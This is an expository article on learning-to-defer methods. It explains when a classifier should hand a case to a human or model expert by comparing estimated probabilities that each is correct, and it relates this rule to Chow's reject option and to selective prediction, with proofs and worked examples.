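# Learning to defer by predicting expert error: the confidence-comparison rule and its foundations

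## The deferral problem and its parts

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies systems in which a model and an expert share one stream of cases. For each case, the system either gives the model's answer or hands the case to the expert, whose answer is then final. The expert is often a person, such as a radiologist or a content moderator, and sometimes a larger and more expensive model. The model and the expert often make mistakes on different cases, so a system that sends each case to whichever is more likely to get it right can do better than either alone. The hard part is judging which is more likely to be right before asking the expert. For each case, the method covered here estimates the probability that the model is right and the probability that the expert would be, and chooses whichever has the higher probability.

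Eye screening for people with diabetes is an example of the deferral problem. High blood sugar can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness. Doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye and grade each one from 1 (no disease) to 5 (the most advanced form). Patients at grade 3 or above need to be referred to a specialist straight away. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied a neural network that uses the same photographs to decide whether to refer. The network gives each grade a probability, and the patient is referred if the probabilities of grades 3 to 5 add up to more than a cut-off. On average the network made fewer mistakes than the doctors, but on about one photograph in twenty the doctors were less likely to err. A clinic with both must therefore choose, for each photograph, whether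 to use the network's decision or a doctor's.

### Classifier, expert and rejector

The network in this example is the *classifier*, the model that answers every case the system doesn't defer. The doctor is the *expert*, which here means whoever answers the deferred cases, regardless of their accuracy. The *rejector* is the part of the system that decides whether the classifier or the expert answers each case.

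Write x for the case (the photograph), y for its true label, h(x) for the classifier's answer and m for the expert's. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, define the rejector as a function r(x) that equals 0 when the classifier answers and 1 when the expert does. The system's error on a case is then

(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}

where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Only one of the two terms ever counts. If the doctor would have misread a photograph that the network answers, the system loses nothing by it, and the same goes for a network error on a photograph that the doctor reads.

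The rejector works with two probabilities:

- p(x), the *classifier confidence*: the probability that h(x) = y, given x.
- q(x), the *expert confidence*: the probability that m = y, given x.

Both symbols also stand for estimates of these probabilities, since nobody knows the exact values. Expert confidence is an outside estimate of how likely the doctor is to be right, not a measure of how sure the doctor feels. Where many doctors have graded the same photograph, one can calculate it from their grades. If two out of ten disagreed with the reference grade, q(x) is 0.8. A new photograph has no grades, so a model has to predict q(x) from the image.

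The expert may also have information that the system lacks. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) assume that a doctor can run tests whose results never reach the model. Since q(x) depends only on the system's input, it averages over whatever the doctor might find. The expert's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study with 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader correctly clears, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. An estimate of q(x) that ignores the time of day would be too low for healthy patients early in the morning and too high late in the morning.

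None of these definitions requires a human expert. Madras and colleagues already allowed the expert to be a proprietary model whose inner workings the designer cannot see or change. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, gives two reasons for using a larger model as the expert. Language models sometimes produce false statements ("hallucinations"), and a more capable model can take over the uncertain cases. Large models are also expensive to run, so letting a small model handle the cases it can saves money. A chain from a small model to a large one is usually called a cascade, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) treats deciding when to pass a case to the next model as closely related to learning to defer.

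The rejector normally has to decide before it has the expert's answer, whether the expert is a person or a model. Getting the answer takes the doctor's time or the large model's computation, and avoiding that is much of the reason for having a classifier at all. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the router commits to a fee for each consultation before it sees the answer. Because the answer comes only after the decision, q(x) has to be a forecast based on x alone. Their method also corrects the answer once it arrives, for instance by removing a weather model's steady upward bias. Ordinary deferral uses the answer uncorrected, so q(x) measures how often the raw answer is right.

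### The four steps

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) call the procedure the confidence score method in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*.

1. Train the classifier on cases with known labels, without regard to the expert, and obtain from it a confidence p(x) for each answer.
2. Train the *expert-error predictor*. Take past cases that the expert answered, mark each one 1 if the expert's answer matched the true label and 0 if it did not, and train a second model to predict the mark from x. Its output is q(x).
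3. When a new case arrives, compute both numbers and compare them. The *confidence-comparison rule* is to defer when q(x), less any fee for asking the expert, is at least p(x).
4. Route the case. Either the classifier's answer goes out, or the expert looks at the case and the expert's answer goes out.

Four invented photographs illustrate the rule. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, so a fee of 0.05 for asking the doctor is a twentieth of the loss from a mistake.

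| Photograph | p(x), network | q(x), doctor | Who answers, no fee | Who answers, fee 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | network | network |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | doctor | doctor |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | network | network |
| D | 0.90 | 0.94 | doctor | network |

The network is least confident on photograph C, but the rule still assigns C to the network because the doctor would probably do worse. On photograph D the network is 90% likely to be right, but the rule without a fee defers to the doctor, who is even more likely to be right. Adding the fee reverses that decision. Over the four photographs, the expected number of right answers is 3.17 for the network alone, 3.34 for the doctor alone, and 3.41 for the rule without a fee, which consults the doctor twice.

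The *one-sided threshold rule*, by contrast, defers whenever p(x) falls below a fixed value and never estimates q(x). It always defers photograph C first, which is a mistake. The best result possible with any threshold here is 3.36, which requires three consultations.

*Coverage* is the share of cases that the classifier answers, and the *deferral rate* is the share that goes to the expert; the two add up to 100%. In the table, coverage is 50% without the fee and 75% with it. The accuracy of the whole system is

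coverage × (classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps) + deferral rate × (expert's accuracy on the cases it receives).

This formula does not include the overall accuracy of the model or the expert. Depending on which cases the rejector defers, a mediocre expert can be worth consulting and an excellent one can add little.

Step 3 also assumes that 0.90 means the same thing from both models. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. Neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Raghu and colleagues had to convert their network's raw output before they could use it as a probability of error.

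A separate property, *discrimination*, is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor can be calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose the expert-error predictor in the example returned 0.835, the doctor's average, for every photograph. It would be calibrated, but the rule would then defer whenever p(x) is 0.835 or lower. That is a one-sided threshold, and it would send photograph C to the doctor.

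### Training data

The method needs inputs x, true labels y, and the expert's answers m on at least some of the inputs. Mozannar and Sontag write the training set as triples (x, y, m). The classifier uses only x and y, so a team that trains the parts separately can fit the classifier on a large labelled collection and the expert-error predictor on the smaller subset that the expert has also answered.

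The true label must come from a source other than the expert under study. If one doctor's grade served as both y and m, that doctor would never be counted as wrong, q(x) would be 1 everywhere, and the rejector would send every photograph to the doctor. To evaluate their system, Raghu and colleagues used a small set of photographs, each with many individual grades and one adjudicated grade that several doctors settled by discussion. Adjudicated grades are expensive, and many workplaces have nothing like them. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, object that deferral methods require either labels independent of the human decision-makers or human answers on every instance, though neither is often feasible.

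Later work requires fewer expert annotations. In the standard setting, every expert annotates every training case. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, let each expert annotate only a portion of the cases. Their method infers the missing annotations during training, and they tested it with 30%, 50% and 70% of the expert annotations removed at random.

Random gaps are easier to handle, but once a system is running, the expert answers only the cases the rejector sends, so the gaps depend on the rejector's choices. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) works under this restriction, with feedback only for the action the system chose. A clinic that retrained its expert-error predictor only on such records would learn much about the doctor's accuracy on photographs where the predictor already favoured the doctor, but very little about the rest.

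### Deferring, abstaining and advising

A classifier with a *reject option* can abstain when it is likely to make a mistake. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys such models. In the usual formulation, every abstention incurs the same fixed penalty, and training does not take into account what happens to the case afterwards. With deferral, an expert answers instead and can be wrong. The penalty for passing on a case is therefore the expert's chance of error, 1 − q(x), plus the fee, and it varies from case to case. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection is the special case of deferral in which the expert's loss is constant.

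They illustrate the difference with skin cancer. Suppose a model is bad at spotting amelanocytic melanoma, a form without the usual pigment, and passes such cases to a doctor who is even worse at it. A model that only abstains when unsure will keep passing them on. A deferring system should classify them itself, as with photograph C.

Mozannar and Sontag describe showing a person the model's answer as the reverse of deferral, because the expert then does the rejector's job of deciding whether to accept the classifier's answer. In plain deferral the doctor reads the photograph unaided, and q(x) refers to the unaided doctor. Past answers from doctors who had already seen the model's output would therefore not measure q(x).

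*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tests whether deferral improves when the system can also choose to give the expert AI guidance. It uses 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI assistance 92.3%. Ordinary deferral, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the rejector could also choose a radiologist with AI guidance, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a human. The size of this gain is uncertain because 97.5% is the best result from 40 combinations of rejector and input features on a small dataset, and the "radiologist" is a composite of up to ten people. Still, there was a lot of room to improve accuracy by choosing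 among the three options case by case, even though their averages were nearly identical. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) generalises the idea to a system that chooses both who answers and which extra information that expert receives, making both choices before it sees the information.

### Origins

The subject goes back to machines for reading printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, asked how such a machine could make the fewest errors for a given rejection rate, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the general relation between errors and rejections. Madras and colleagues introduced the term "learning to defer" for systems that take the next decision-maker's weaknesses into account. In 2019 Raghu and colleagues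 trained two additional networks, one to predict the doctors' errors and one to predict the diagnostic network's, and ranked photographs by the difference between the two predictions. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag published a training objective that fits the classifier and rejector together. Mou and colleagues credit it as the first consistent surrogate loss for the problem, meaning a smooth substitute for the error count that leads to the best possible decisions, given unlimited data and no restriction on the model.

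## Why comparing two confidences is the best rule

If p(x) and q(x) are exact probabilities, no rejector that sees only x can make fewer mistakes than the confidence-comparison rule. Mozannar and Sontag prove this and also identify the classifier that belongs with the rule. They write the system's expected error as an average over cases and then minimize each case's share. The same steps give the versions with a fee, with a classifier that is already trained, and with some mistakes counting more than others.

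### The proof

The expected error L(h, r) is the system's error on a single case, as defined earlier, averaged over cases x, true labels y and expert answers m. One can take the average in two stages, first over y and m for a given x, and then over x. Once x is given, h(x) and r(x) are known, so the inner average only turns the two 1{...} terms into probabilities:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · P(h(x) ≠ y | x) + r(x) · P(m ≠ y | x) ]

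Here E is the average over cases, and P( · | x) is a probability given x. The chance of error is the classifier's on each case the system keeps and the expert's on each case it defers.

Suppose h and r can be any functions. Then the decision on one photograph does not restrict the decision on any other, so we can minimise the average by minimising the bracket separately for each x.

Begin with the classifier. Write η_k(x) for the probability that the true label is k, given x. If the system keeps the case and answers k, its chance of error is 1 − η_k(x), which is smallest for the most probable label. If the system defers the case, h(x) has no effect on the error. So whatever the rejector does, the best classifier is

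h\*(x) = the label k with the largest η_k(x).

The rejector then has two numbers to choose between. Keeping the case gives an error of 1 − max η_k(x), where max η_k(x) is the probability of the most probable label. Deferring it gives 1 − q(x). Deferring is at least as good when 1 − q(x) ≤ 1 − max η_k(x), so

r\*(x) = 1 if q(x) ≥ max η_k(x), and 0 otherwise.

No other classifier h′ and rejector r′ can do better than this pair. On each x, their expected error is either that of the label h′(x) or the expert's, 1 − q(x). Neither can be lower than the smaller of 1 − max η_k(x) and 1 − q(x), which is the expected error of h\* and r\*. This holds for every x, so averaging gives L(h′, r′) ≥ L(h\*, r\*). The confidence of h\* is p(x) = max η_k(x), so r\* is the confidence-comparison rule without a fee. In a tie, predicting and deferring have the same expected error.

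The proof extends directly to several experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) treats the system as choosing one action from a list that contains "predict class k" for each of K classes and "defer to expert j" for each of J experts. The best decision is the action with the smallest chance of error given x.

The optimal classifier h\* is the target of ordinary training, and its definition doesn't involve the expert. Specialising in the cases the classifier will keep can't improve on h\*, because h\* already gives the best possible answer on every case. This assumes that h(x) can be chosen separately for each x. A small network or a linear model can often improve on some cases only by getting worse on others, and then the best classifier depends on which cases the expert takes.

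### A worked example

Suppose the cases fall into four equally common groups, and the rejector can tell which group a case belongs to.

| Group | p, classifier | q, expert | q − p | Who answers, no fee | Who answers, fee 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 | classifier | classifier |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | expert | classifier |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | classifier | classifier |
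| D | 0.55 | 0.85 | +0.30 | expert | expert |

The classifier alone is right on 73.25% of cases, the average of its column, and the expert alone on 80%. The rule takes the larger number in each row, so it defers B and D and is right on (0.98 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.85) / 4 = 83.25% of cases. No other assignment of the four groups does better. Sending everything to the expert scores 3.25 points lower than the rule because the classifier is more accurate on groups A and C. As with the four photographs, a cut-off on p alone also does worse than the rule.

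Some wrong decisions do much more harm than others. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that each departure from the best rule adds an expected loss of exactly the gap between the two models' chances of being right, adjusted for any fee. Group A is a quarter of the cases and has a gap of 0.03, so deferring it by mistake lowers accuracy by 0.75 points. Keeping group D by mistake lowers it by 7.5 points. Overestimating q by 0.05 would reverse the decision on A but not on D, so small errors in the two estimates do harm only where the decision is close.

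### A classifier that is already trained

The proof pairs the rule with the best possible classifier, but a clinic will usually have a flawed network and may be unable to retrain it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* covers this situation by fixing both models and choosing only the rejector. The classifier step of the proof is then unnecessary. The rejector step is the same, except that the probability of error from keeping a case is now 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the true probability of the label the fixed classifier gives. The best rejector still defers when q(x) is at least p(x).

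The difference matters when the classifier's answer is not the most probable label. Suppose a photograph's true probabilities are 0.7 for "no referral" and 0.3 for "refer", and the network answers "refer". Then p(x) is 0.3, so a doctor with q(x) = 0.6 should get the photograph. An ideal classifier would have kept it, because its answer, "no referral", would be right with probability 0.7. The network may report 90% confidence in "refer", but the proof uses the true probability, and a rejector that relied on the reported figure would keep the case.

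### A fee for asking the expert

Let c be the fee for one consultation, in units where a mistake costs 1. The system now minimises its expected error plus c times its deferral rate. Deferring a case contributes 1 − q(x) + c, keeping it still contributes 1 − p(x), and the smaller number wins:

defer when q(x) − c ≥ p(x).

The expert's advantage has to cover the fee. In the example, its advantage on group B is 0.10, less than the fee of 0.15, so the classifier now handles B. The advantage on D is 0.30, so the system still defers D. Accuracy falls to (0.98 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.85) / 4 = 80.75%, and the system consults the expert half as often.

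| Policy | Deferral rate | Accuracy | Accuracy minus fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0% | 73.25% | 73.25% |
| Expert alone | 100% | 80.00% | 65.00% |
| Rule that ignores the fee | 50% | 83.25% | 75.75% |
| Rule that includes the fee | 25% | 80.75% | 77.00% |

The rule that includes the fee is 2.5 points less accurate but performs better overall once consultation fees are counted. Any fee between 0.10 and 0.30 leads to the same decisions here, and above 0.30 the system never consults the expert.

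Mozannar and Sontag let the fee vary by case, which suits a larger model that charges more for longer documents. With several experts, each can have its own fee, and the system picks the expert with the lowest sum of fee and expected loss. Montreuil and colleagues, in their work on giving experts advice, add a second fee for the information passed to the expert. For each expert, the system first finds the source of information with the lowest sum of fee and resulting loss, with "no advice" always among the options. It then compares the experts. An expert who would lose the comparison without advice can therefore win it if the advice reduces that expert's loss by enough to outweigh the added fee.

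*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research still sets the fee to zero. Published accuracy figures for deferral systems therefore usually leave out the cost of the expert's time.

### Mistakes with unequal costs

So far we have treated all mistakes as equally bad, but in fraud screening, approving a fraudulent application may be far worse than turning away an honest one. The quantity to minimise is then the expected loss, which is the probability of each kind of mistake times its loss, added up over all kinds. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, derive the rule for arbitrary losses, which is to defer when the best expert's expected loss is no greater than that of any label the classifier could give. If every mistake has a loss of 1, this reduces to comparing confidences. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues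 (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, show that with a fixed classifier and a fee c for deferring, the rule is to defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c.

Bank fraud detection shows why q(x) alone is no longer enough. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) studies applications for bank accounts. In its main setting, a false alarm costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 17.5 false alarms. If an application has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, approving it has an expected cost of 0.10, and rejecting it has an expected cost of 0.90 × 0.057 = 0.051. Rejecting is therefore the better automatic decision, even though it is wrong for 90% of such applications.

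Now suppose an analyst would be right on 92% of such applications. If all the analyst's mistakes are false alarms, the expected cost of deferring is 0.08 × 0.057 = 0.005, and the system should defer. If they are all missed frauds, the expected cost is 0.08, and the system should reject the application itself. Because q(x) is 0.92 in both cases, the system also needs an estimate of how likely the analyst is to make each kind of mistake to decide correctly.

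Alves and colleagues account for this when they train the classifier and the expert-error predictor, by multiplying the loss on each case by the cost of getting that case wrong. A fraudulent application has a weight of 1 and an honest one 0.057. Both models then estimate probabilities for a population in which fraud is much more common. For the application above, the probability of fraud rises from 10% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.051) = 66%, which becomes the classifier's confidence in rejecting. The analyst's confidence becomes 97% if the mistakes are all false alarms and 47% if they are all missed frauds.

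Comparing these reweighted confidences gives the same decisions as comparing expected costs, because the reweighting divides both costs by the same number, the average weight of such applications. A team can therefore keep the confidence-comparison rule and account for the costs in training. But if the costs change, the team must retrain both models.

### Assumptions behind the rule

The proof requires only the probability that the expert's answer is right given x. It doesn't depend on how the expert arrives at the answer, so the rule also covers experts with private information.

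When the classifier is the best possible one, private information is in fact the only reason to defer. Suppose that the expert sees nothing beyond x. Then, for a given x, the expert's answer carries no further information about the true label, and

q(x) = the sum over labels k of η_k(x) · P(m = k | x).

This is a weighted average of the label probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the labels have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, an expert who picks the likelier one 90% of the time is right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, while h\* is right 70% of the time. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a person can beat the ideal classifier only because they have a richer set of features. In the four-group example, the expert's lead on B and D must come from private information, flaws in the classifier, or both.

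Private information also limits what the rule can achieve, because the rejector has no access to it. Suppose the doctor's 50% accuracy on group C comes from a test that leads to the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong answer in the rest. A rejector that could tell these halves apart would defer the first and keep the second. If the classifier were right 60% of the time in both halves, accuracy on group C would be 80%. The confidence-comparison rule uses only the doctor's average of 50%, so it keeps the whole group and gets 60%. It is still the best rule for a rejector that has only x, and better estimates of p(x) and q(x) would not close this gap. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that a rejector will probably have some excess error that it cannot remove whenever the person relies on hidden features.

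The proof also requires the expert to behave the same way whether or not the system has deferred. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) lists this among the defining assumptions of learning to defer, which treats the human as a fixed decision-maker who does not learn. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) casts doubt on this assumption. In its experiments with real conservation data, what people were told about a deferred case significantly affected their accuracy. Telling them that the system had deferred, without showing them its prediction, improved their performance considerably.

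*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians who knew the AI had withheld its prediction made significantly more false negative errors, although withholding predictions undid part of the harm from inaccurate ones. Unlike the experts in plain deferral, these clinicians saw the AI's predictions on other cases, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, estimates of q(x) based on past answers from people who received no such notice may be wrong for deferred cases. If a notice of deferral lowered the expert's accuracy on group B from 0.90 to 0.78, deferring B would lower accuracy, because the classifier's accuracy there is 0.80.

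An expert's accuracy can also change over time. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators in an image dataset whose accuracy fell by more than ten points between the first and second halves of their sessions, though all nine had passed the dataset's attention checks. Their version of the rule replaces q(x) with the probability that the expert is right on case x at time t. The proof still holds at each time, and the best classifier stays the same because the true labels do not depend on time. Their system tracks the expert by using the result of the most recent deferred case in the next decision. In tests with simulated experts, it was consistently more accurate than deferral that ignored time.

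This repair works when the drift depends only on time. But if each deferred case tires the expert, deferring now lowers q on later cases. Minimising the error one case at a time then no longer minimises the total, and it may be better to save the expert for cases with a larger gap. Mou and colleagues point to work by Zhang and colleagues (2026), which models accuracy as a function of accumulated workload and learns the deferral policy by reinforcement learning, a method suited to decisions with delayed effects.

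Finally, the rule assumes that only one party answers, which can waste a lot of information. Pugnana and colleagues give an example with four possible labels, each matching one combination of two yes-or-no features. The classifier sees one feature, such as a summary of vital signs, and the expert sees the other, such as something from the patient's oral history. Each feature narrows the label down to two, and each party then guesses between them. Both p(x) and q(x) are 0.5 on every case, so every rejector has 50% accuracy. Even an *oracle router*, an imaginary rejector that picks a right answer whenever either party has one, would reach only 75%, because both guesses are wrong a quarter of the time. A model that received both features would always be right.

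Pugnana and colleagues therefore let the system ask the expert for input and feed it into a second model, which gives the final answer. The input can be a diagnosis, a test result or a whole medical report. The best policy is again a comparison. The system asks the expert when the first model's expected loss exceeds the second model's by more than a threshold, which depends on how many cases the expert can take. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the second model repeats the expert's answer.

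## How the rule relates to the reject option and selective prediction

The one-sided threshold rule, the classic form of the reject option, is older and simpler than the confidence-comparison rule, and a team can build it without any record of the expert's answers. It remains common. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) give confidence thresholds as their example of how separately trained systems route cases. The threshold rule makes exactly the same decisions as the comparison rule under some conditions, but under others it does worse than sending every case to the expert.

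### Chow's rule

Chow's setting contains a price and no expert. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and rejecting a case costs c, whatever the case. Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely label. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p(x) and rejecting costs c, so the best policy is to

reject when p(x) ≤ 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, for example, the classifier answers only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. At c = 0 it rejects everything. Rejection no longer helps once c reaches the error rate of a random guess, which is 0.5 with two labels and 1 − 1/K with K labels.

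Now put an expert behind the reject option. Suppose the expert is right with the same probability q₀ on every case and charges a fee f. (The letter c stood for the fee in the previous section. Here it is the whole cost of a rejection.) The confidence-comparison rule defers when q₀ − f ≥ p(x), which is Chow's rule with

c = (1 − q₀) + f.

A perfect expert who charges 0.20, a free expert who is right 80% of the time, and an expert who is right 90% of the time and charges 0.10 all give c = 0.20. Chow's rule correctly treats them identically, but a constant c cannot represent an expert whose accuracy changes from case to case.

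The four-group example from the previous section shows how much accuracy that loses. The expert there is right 80% of the time on average, so with no fee Chow's rule has c = 0.20 and rejects groups B, C and D. The system is then right on 80.75% of cases, compared with 83.25% under the confidence-comparison rule. If the expert were right on 80% of the cases in every group, the same decisions would give (0.98 + 0.80 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 4 = 84.5%, and no rule could do better.

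Designers still often assume that the expert is equally accurate on every case. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies yes-or-no decisions in which human reviewers see the uncertain cases and never err. If s is the probability of "yes", a review prevents an error with probability min(s, 1 − s), which is largest at s = 0.5. With a fixed number of reviews, the reviewers should therefore take the cases nearest 0.5. The two cut-offs on s in this policy are equivalent to one cut-off on the probability of the more likely answer. Muric and Minton point out that the symmetry around 0.5 disappears when the goal is a high F1 score, a measure that combines missed positives and false alarms, because the best cut-off for F1 usually lies below 0.5.

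The symmetry also depends on the reviewers being perfect. Suppose they also find ambiguous cases hard, and are right 60% of the time at s = 0.5 but 95% of the time at s = 0.8. A review then adds 10 points of accuracy at 0.5 and 15 points at 0.8, so reviewers should take the more confident cases first.

### Selective prediction: a limit in place of a price

Many organisations cannot give c a value. A hospital may not know how many misdiagnoses one referral is worth, but it may know that its specialists can take a fifth of the cases, or that errors must stay below 5%. *Selective prediction* replaces c with a limit of this kind. A designer can require a minimum coverage (the share of cases the classifier answers) and minimise *selective risk* (the error rate on those cases), or cap selective risk and maximise coverage.

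Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, prove that these two problems and Chow's have the same solution. The classifier gives its best answer when its chance of error is below a cut-off and abstains when it is above. The problems differ only in how the cut-off is set. Their proof is direct, but a coverage limit can be handled more quickly with a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces the limit with a penalty for breaking it.

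Let a(x) be 1 if the classifier answers case x and 0 if it abstains, and suppose it must answer at least a share ω of cases. The best solution answers exactly that share, since dropping the riskiest answers never raises the error rate of the rest. With coverage fixed at ω, minimising selective risk is the same as minimising the total error E[a(x)(1 − p(x))]. Now drop the limit and charge λ for every unanswered case:

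E[ a(x) · (1 − p(x)) + (1 − a(x)) · λ ].

This is Chow's problem with c = λ. A higher λ penalizes abstaining more, which raises coverage, and the right λ makes coverage equal ω.

A *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk at every level of coverage. For the classifier in the four-group example, answering the most confident groups first gives these points:

| Coverage | Groups answered | Selective risk |
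|---|---|---|
| 25% | A | 2.0% |
| 50% | A, B | 11.0% |
| 75% | A, B, C | 20.7% |
| 100% | A, B, C, D | 26.75% |

Requiring 50% coverage corresponds to any c between 0.20 and 0.40, because group B has a 20% chance of error and group C a 40% chance. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it. Franc and colleagues explain that this area is the average selective risk for a coverage chosen uniformly at random.

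A cap on selective risk limits the average error rate over the cases the classifier answers, so the error rate on some of those cases can exceed the cap. With a cap of 11%, the classifier still answers group B, where it is wrong 20% of the time, because group A brings the average down. With a cap of 15%, it can also answer some of group C. Answering a random 32% of that group brings selective risk to 15% and coverage to 58%. The general solution includes a random choice like this for cases exactly at the cut-off, but the random choice matters only when many cases share the same confidence. Franc and Prusa had already worked out which rejection cost corresponds to which cap in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (2019).

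Accounts differ on who first solved the constrained problem. Franc and colleagues credit Pietraszek (2005) with introducing both constrained versions, for two classes and a particular family of rules, and describe the general solutions as unknown. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the optimal classifier for both a fixed cost and a limit on abstention.

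Selective prediction has a practical advantage over comparing confidences because it can meet a coverage limit with any score that ranks cases correctly by risk. An overconfident network therefore does no harm if its ranking is sound, whereas the comparison needs p(x) and q(x) to be on the same scale.

The risk-coverage curve, however, does not measure what happens to the cases the classifier rejects. Answering A and B gives the lowest selective risk at 50% coverage. But in a deferral system the expert gets C and D, and the system is right on only (0.98 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.85) / 4 = 78.25% of cases, while the expert alone would be right on 80%. The relevant plot for a deferral system is the *deferral curve*, which shows the accuracy of the whole system at each deferral rate.

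*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* applies the Lagrange argument to deferral and shows that, under mild conditions, every limit on the deferral rate has a matching fee. In the four-group example, a limit of 25% matches any fee between 0.10 and 0.30, where the system defers only group D.

### A separate rejector

Chow's rule needs the true p(x), but a working system has only the classifier's score. In *Learning with Rejection* (2016), Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued that a cut-off on the score can fail when the classifier comes from a limited family, such as linear functions. They proposed learning two functions, each from its own family: h(x), whose sign gives the label, and r(x), which rejects the case when it is zero or negative. Rejecting by confidence is the special case r(x) = |h(x)| − γ, where h determines r except for the choice of γ.

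They support the argument with a picture of cases along a line. In a version with invented numbers, cases are spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 10. Below 2 the label is equally likely to be positive or negative, from 2 to 5 it is always negative, and above 5 it is always positive. The classifier can only cut the line at one point, and its best cut is at 5. With that cut, it is wrong on half of the cases below 2 and on no others.

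The classifier's confidence is the distance from its cut at x = 5. A case at x = 1 has a score of 4 and looks safe, although it is a coin flip, while a case at x = 6 has a score of 1 and looks doubtful. To catch all the coin flips with a cut-off on this score, the system would have to reject every case on the line. If each rejection incurs a loss of 0.3, the system does best to reject nothing, for an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A separate rejector r(x) = x − 2 is as simple as the classifier but cuts the line at x = 2, so it rejects only the coin flips, for an average loss of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

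The example is consistent with the result of Franc and colleagues, who prove that for any fixed classifier the best rejector is a cut-off on its true chance of error. Here the true p(x) is 0.5 for x below 2 and 1 elsewhere, and a cut-off on it would work perfectly, but the score is a poor estimate of p(x). So a separate rejector can be useful even without an expert, because it learns where the classifier fails from a source other than the classifier's score.

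Cortes and colleagues also want to choose h and r together, since a classifier that may skip systematic outliers can fit the remaining cases better. Minimising the exact cost is computationally hard for most families, so they minimise a smooth-edged upper bound instead. For a label y of +1 or −1, one version is

max( 1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c·(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2c)), 0 ).

The first term penalises wrong answers and the second penalises rejections. They prove that the functions that minimise the expected value of this loss have the same signs as the best possible h and r. They also bound the extra rejection loss of an imperfect solution by its extra surrogate loss divided by (1 − c)(1 − 2c). This bound loosens as the cost of rejecting rises, with a multiplier of about 1.4 at c = 0.1 and 8.3 at c = 0.4. In experiments, their algorithms could notably outperform the best existing method that rejected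 by confidence.

The method at first handled only two classes. According to Mao, researchers who tried to extend it to more classes found it hard to design a consistent loss and left the problem open. Mao's thesis gives such losses, both for training the classifier and rejector together and for adding a rejector to an already trained classifier.

### When a threshold on p is enough

A separate rejector fixes a bad estimate of p(x). Even a perfect p(x) can be the wrong thing to threshold, though, once an expert answers the rejected cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* gives the condition under which it is the right thing. For every pair of cases x and x′,

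p(x) ≤ p(x′) exactly when p(x) − q(x) ≤ p(x′) − q(x′).

For a threshold on p to be optimal at every deferral rate, ranking the cases by p must give the same order as ranking them by p − q. For any given number of deferrals, the best system defers the cases where p − q is smallest, and a threshold defers the cases where p is smallest. If the two rankings agree, these are the same cases. If they disagree, ties aside, the threshold defers the wrong case at some deferral rate.

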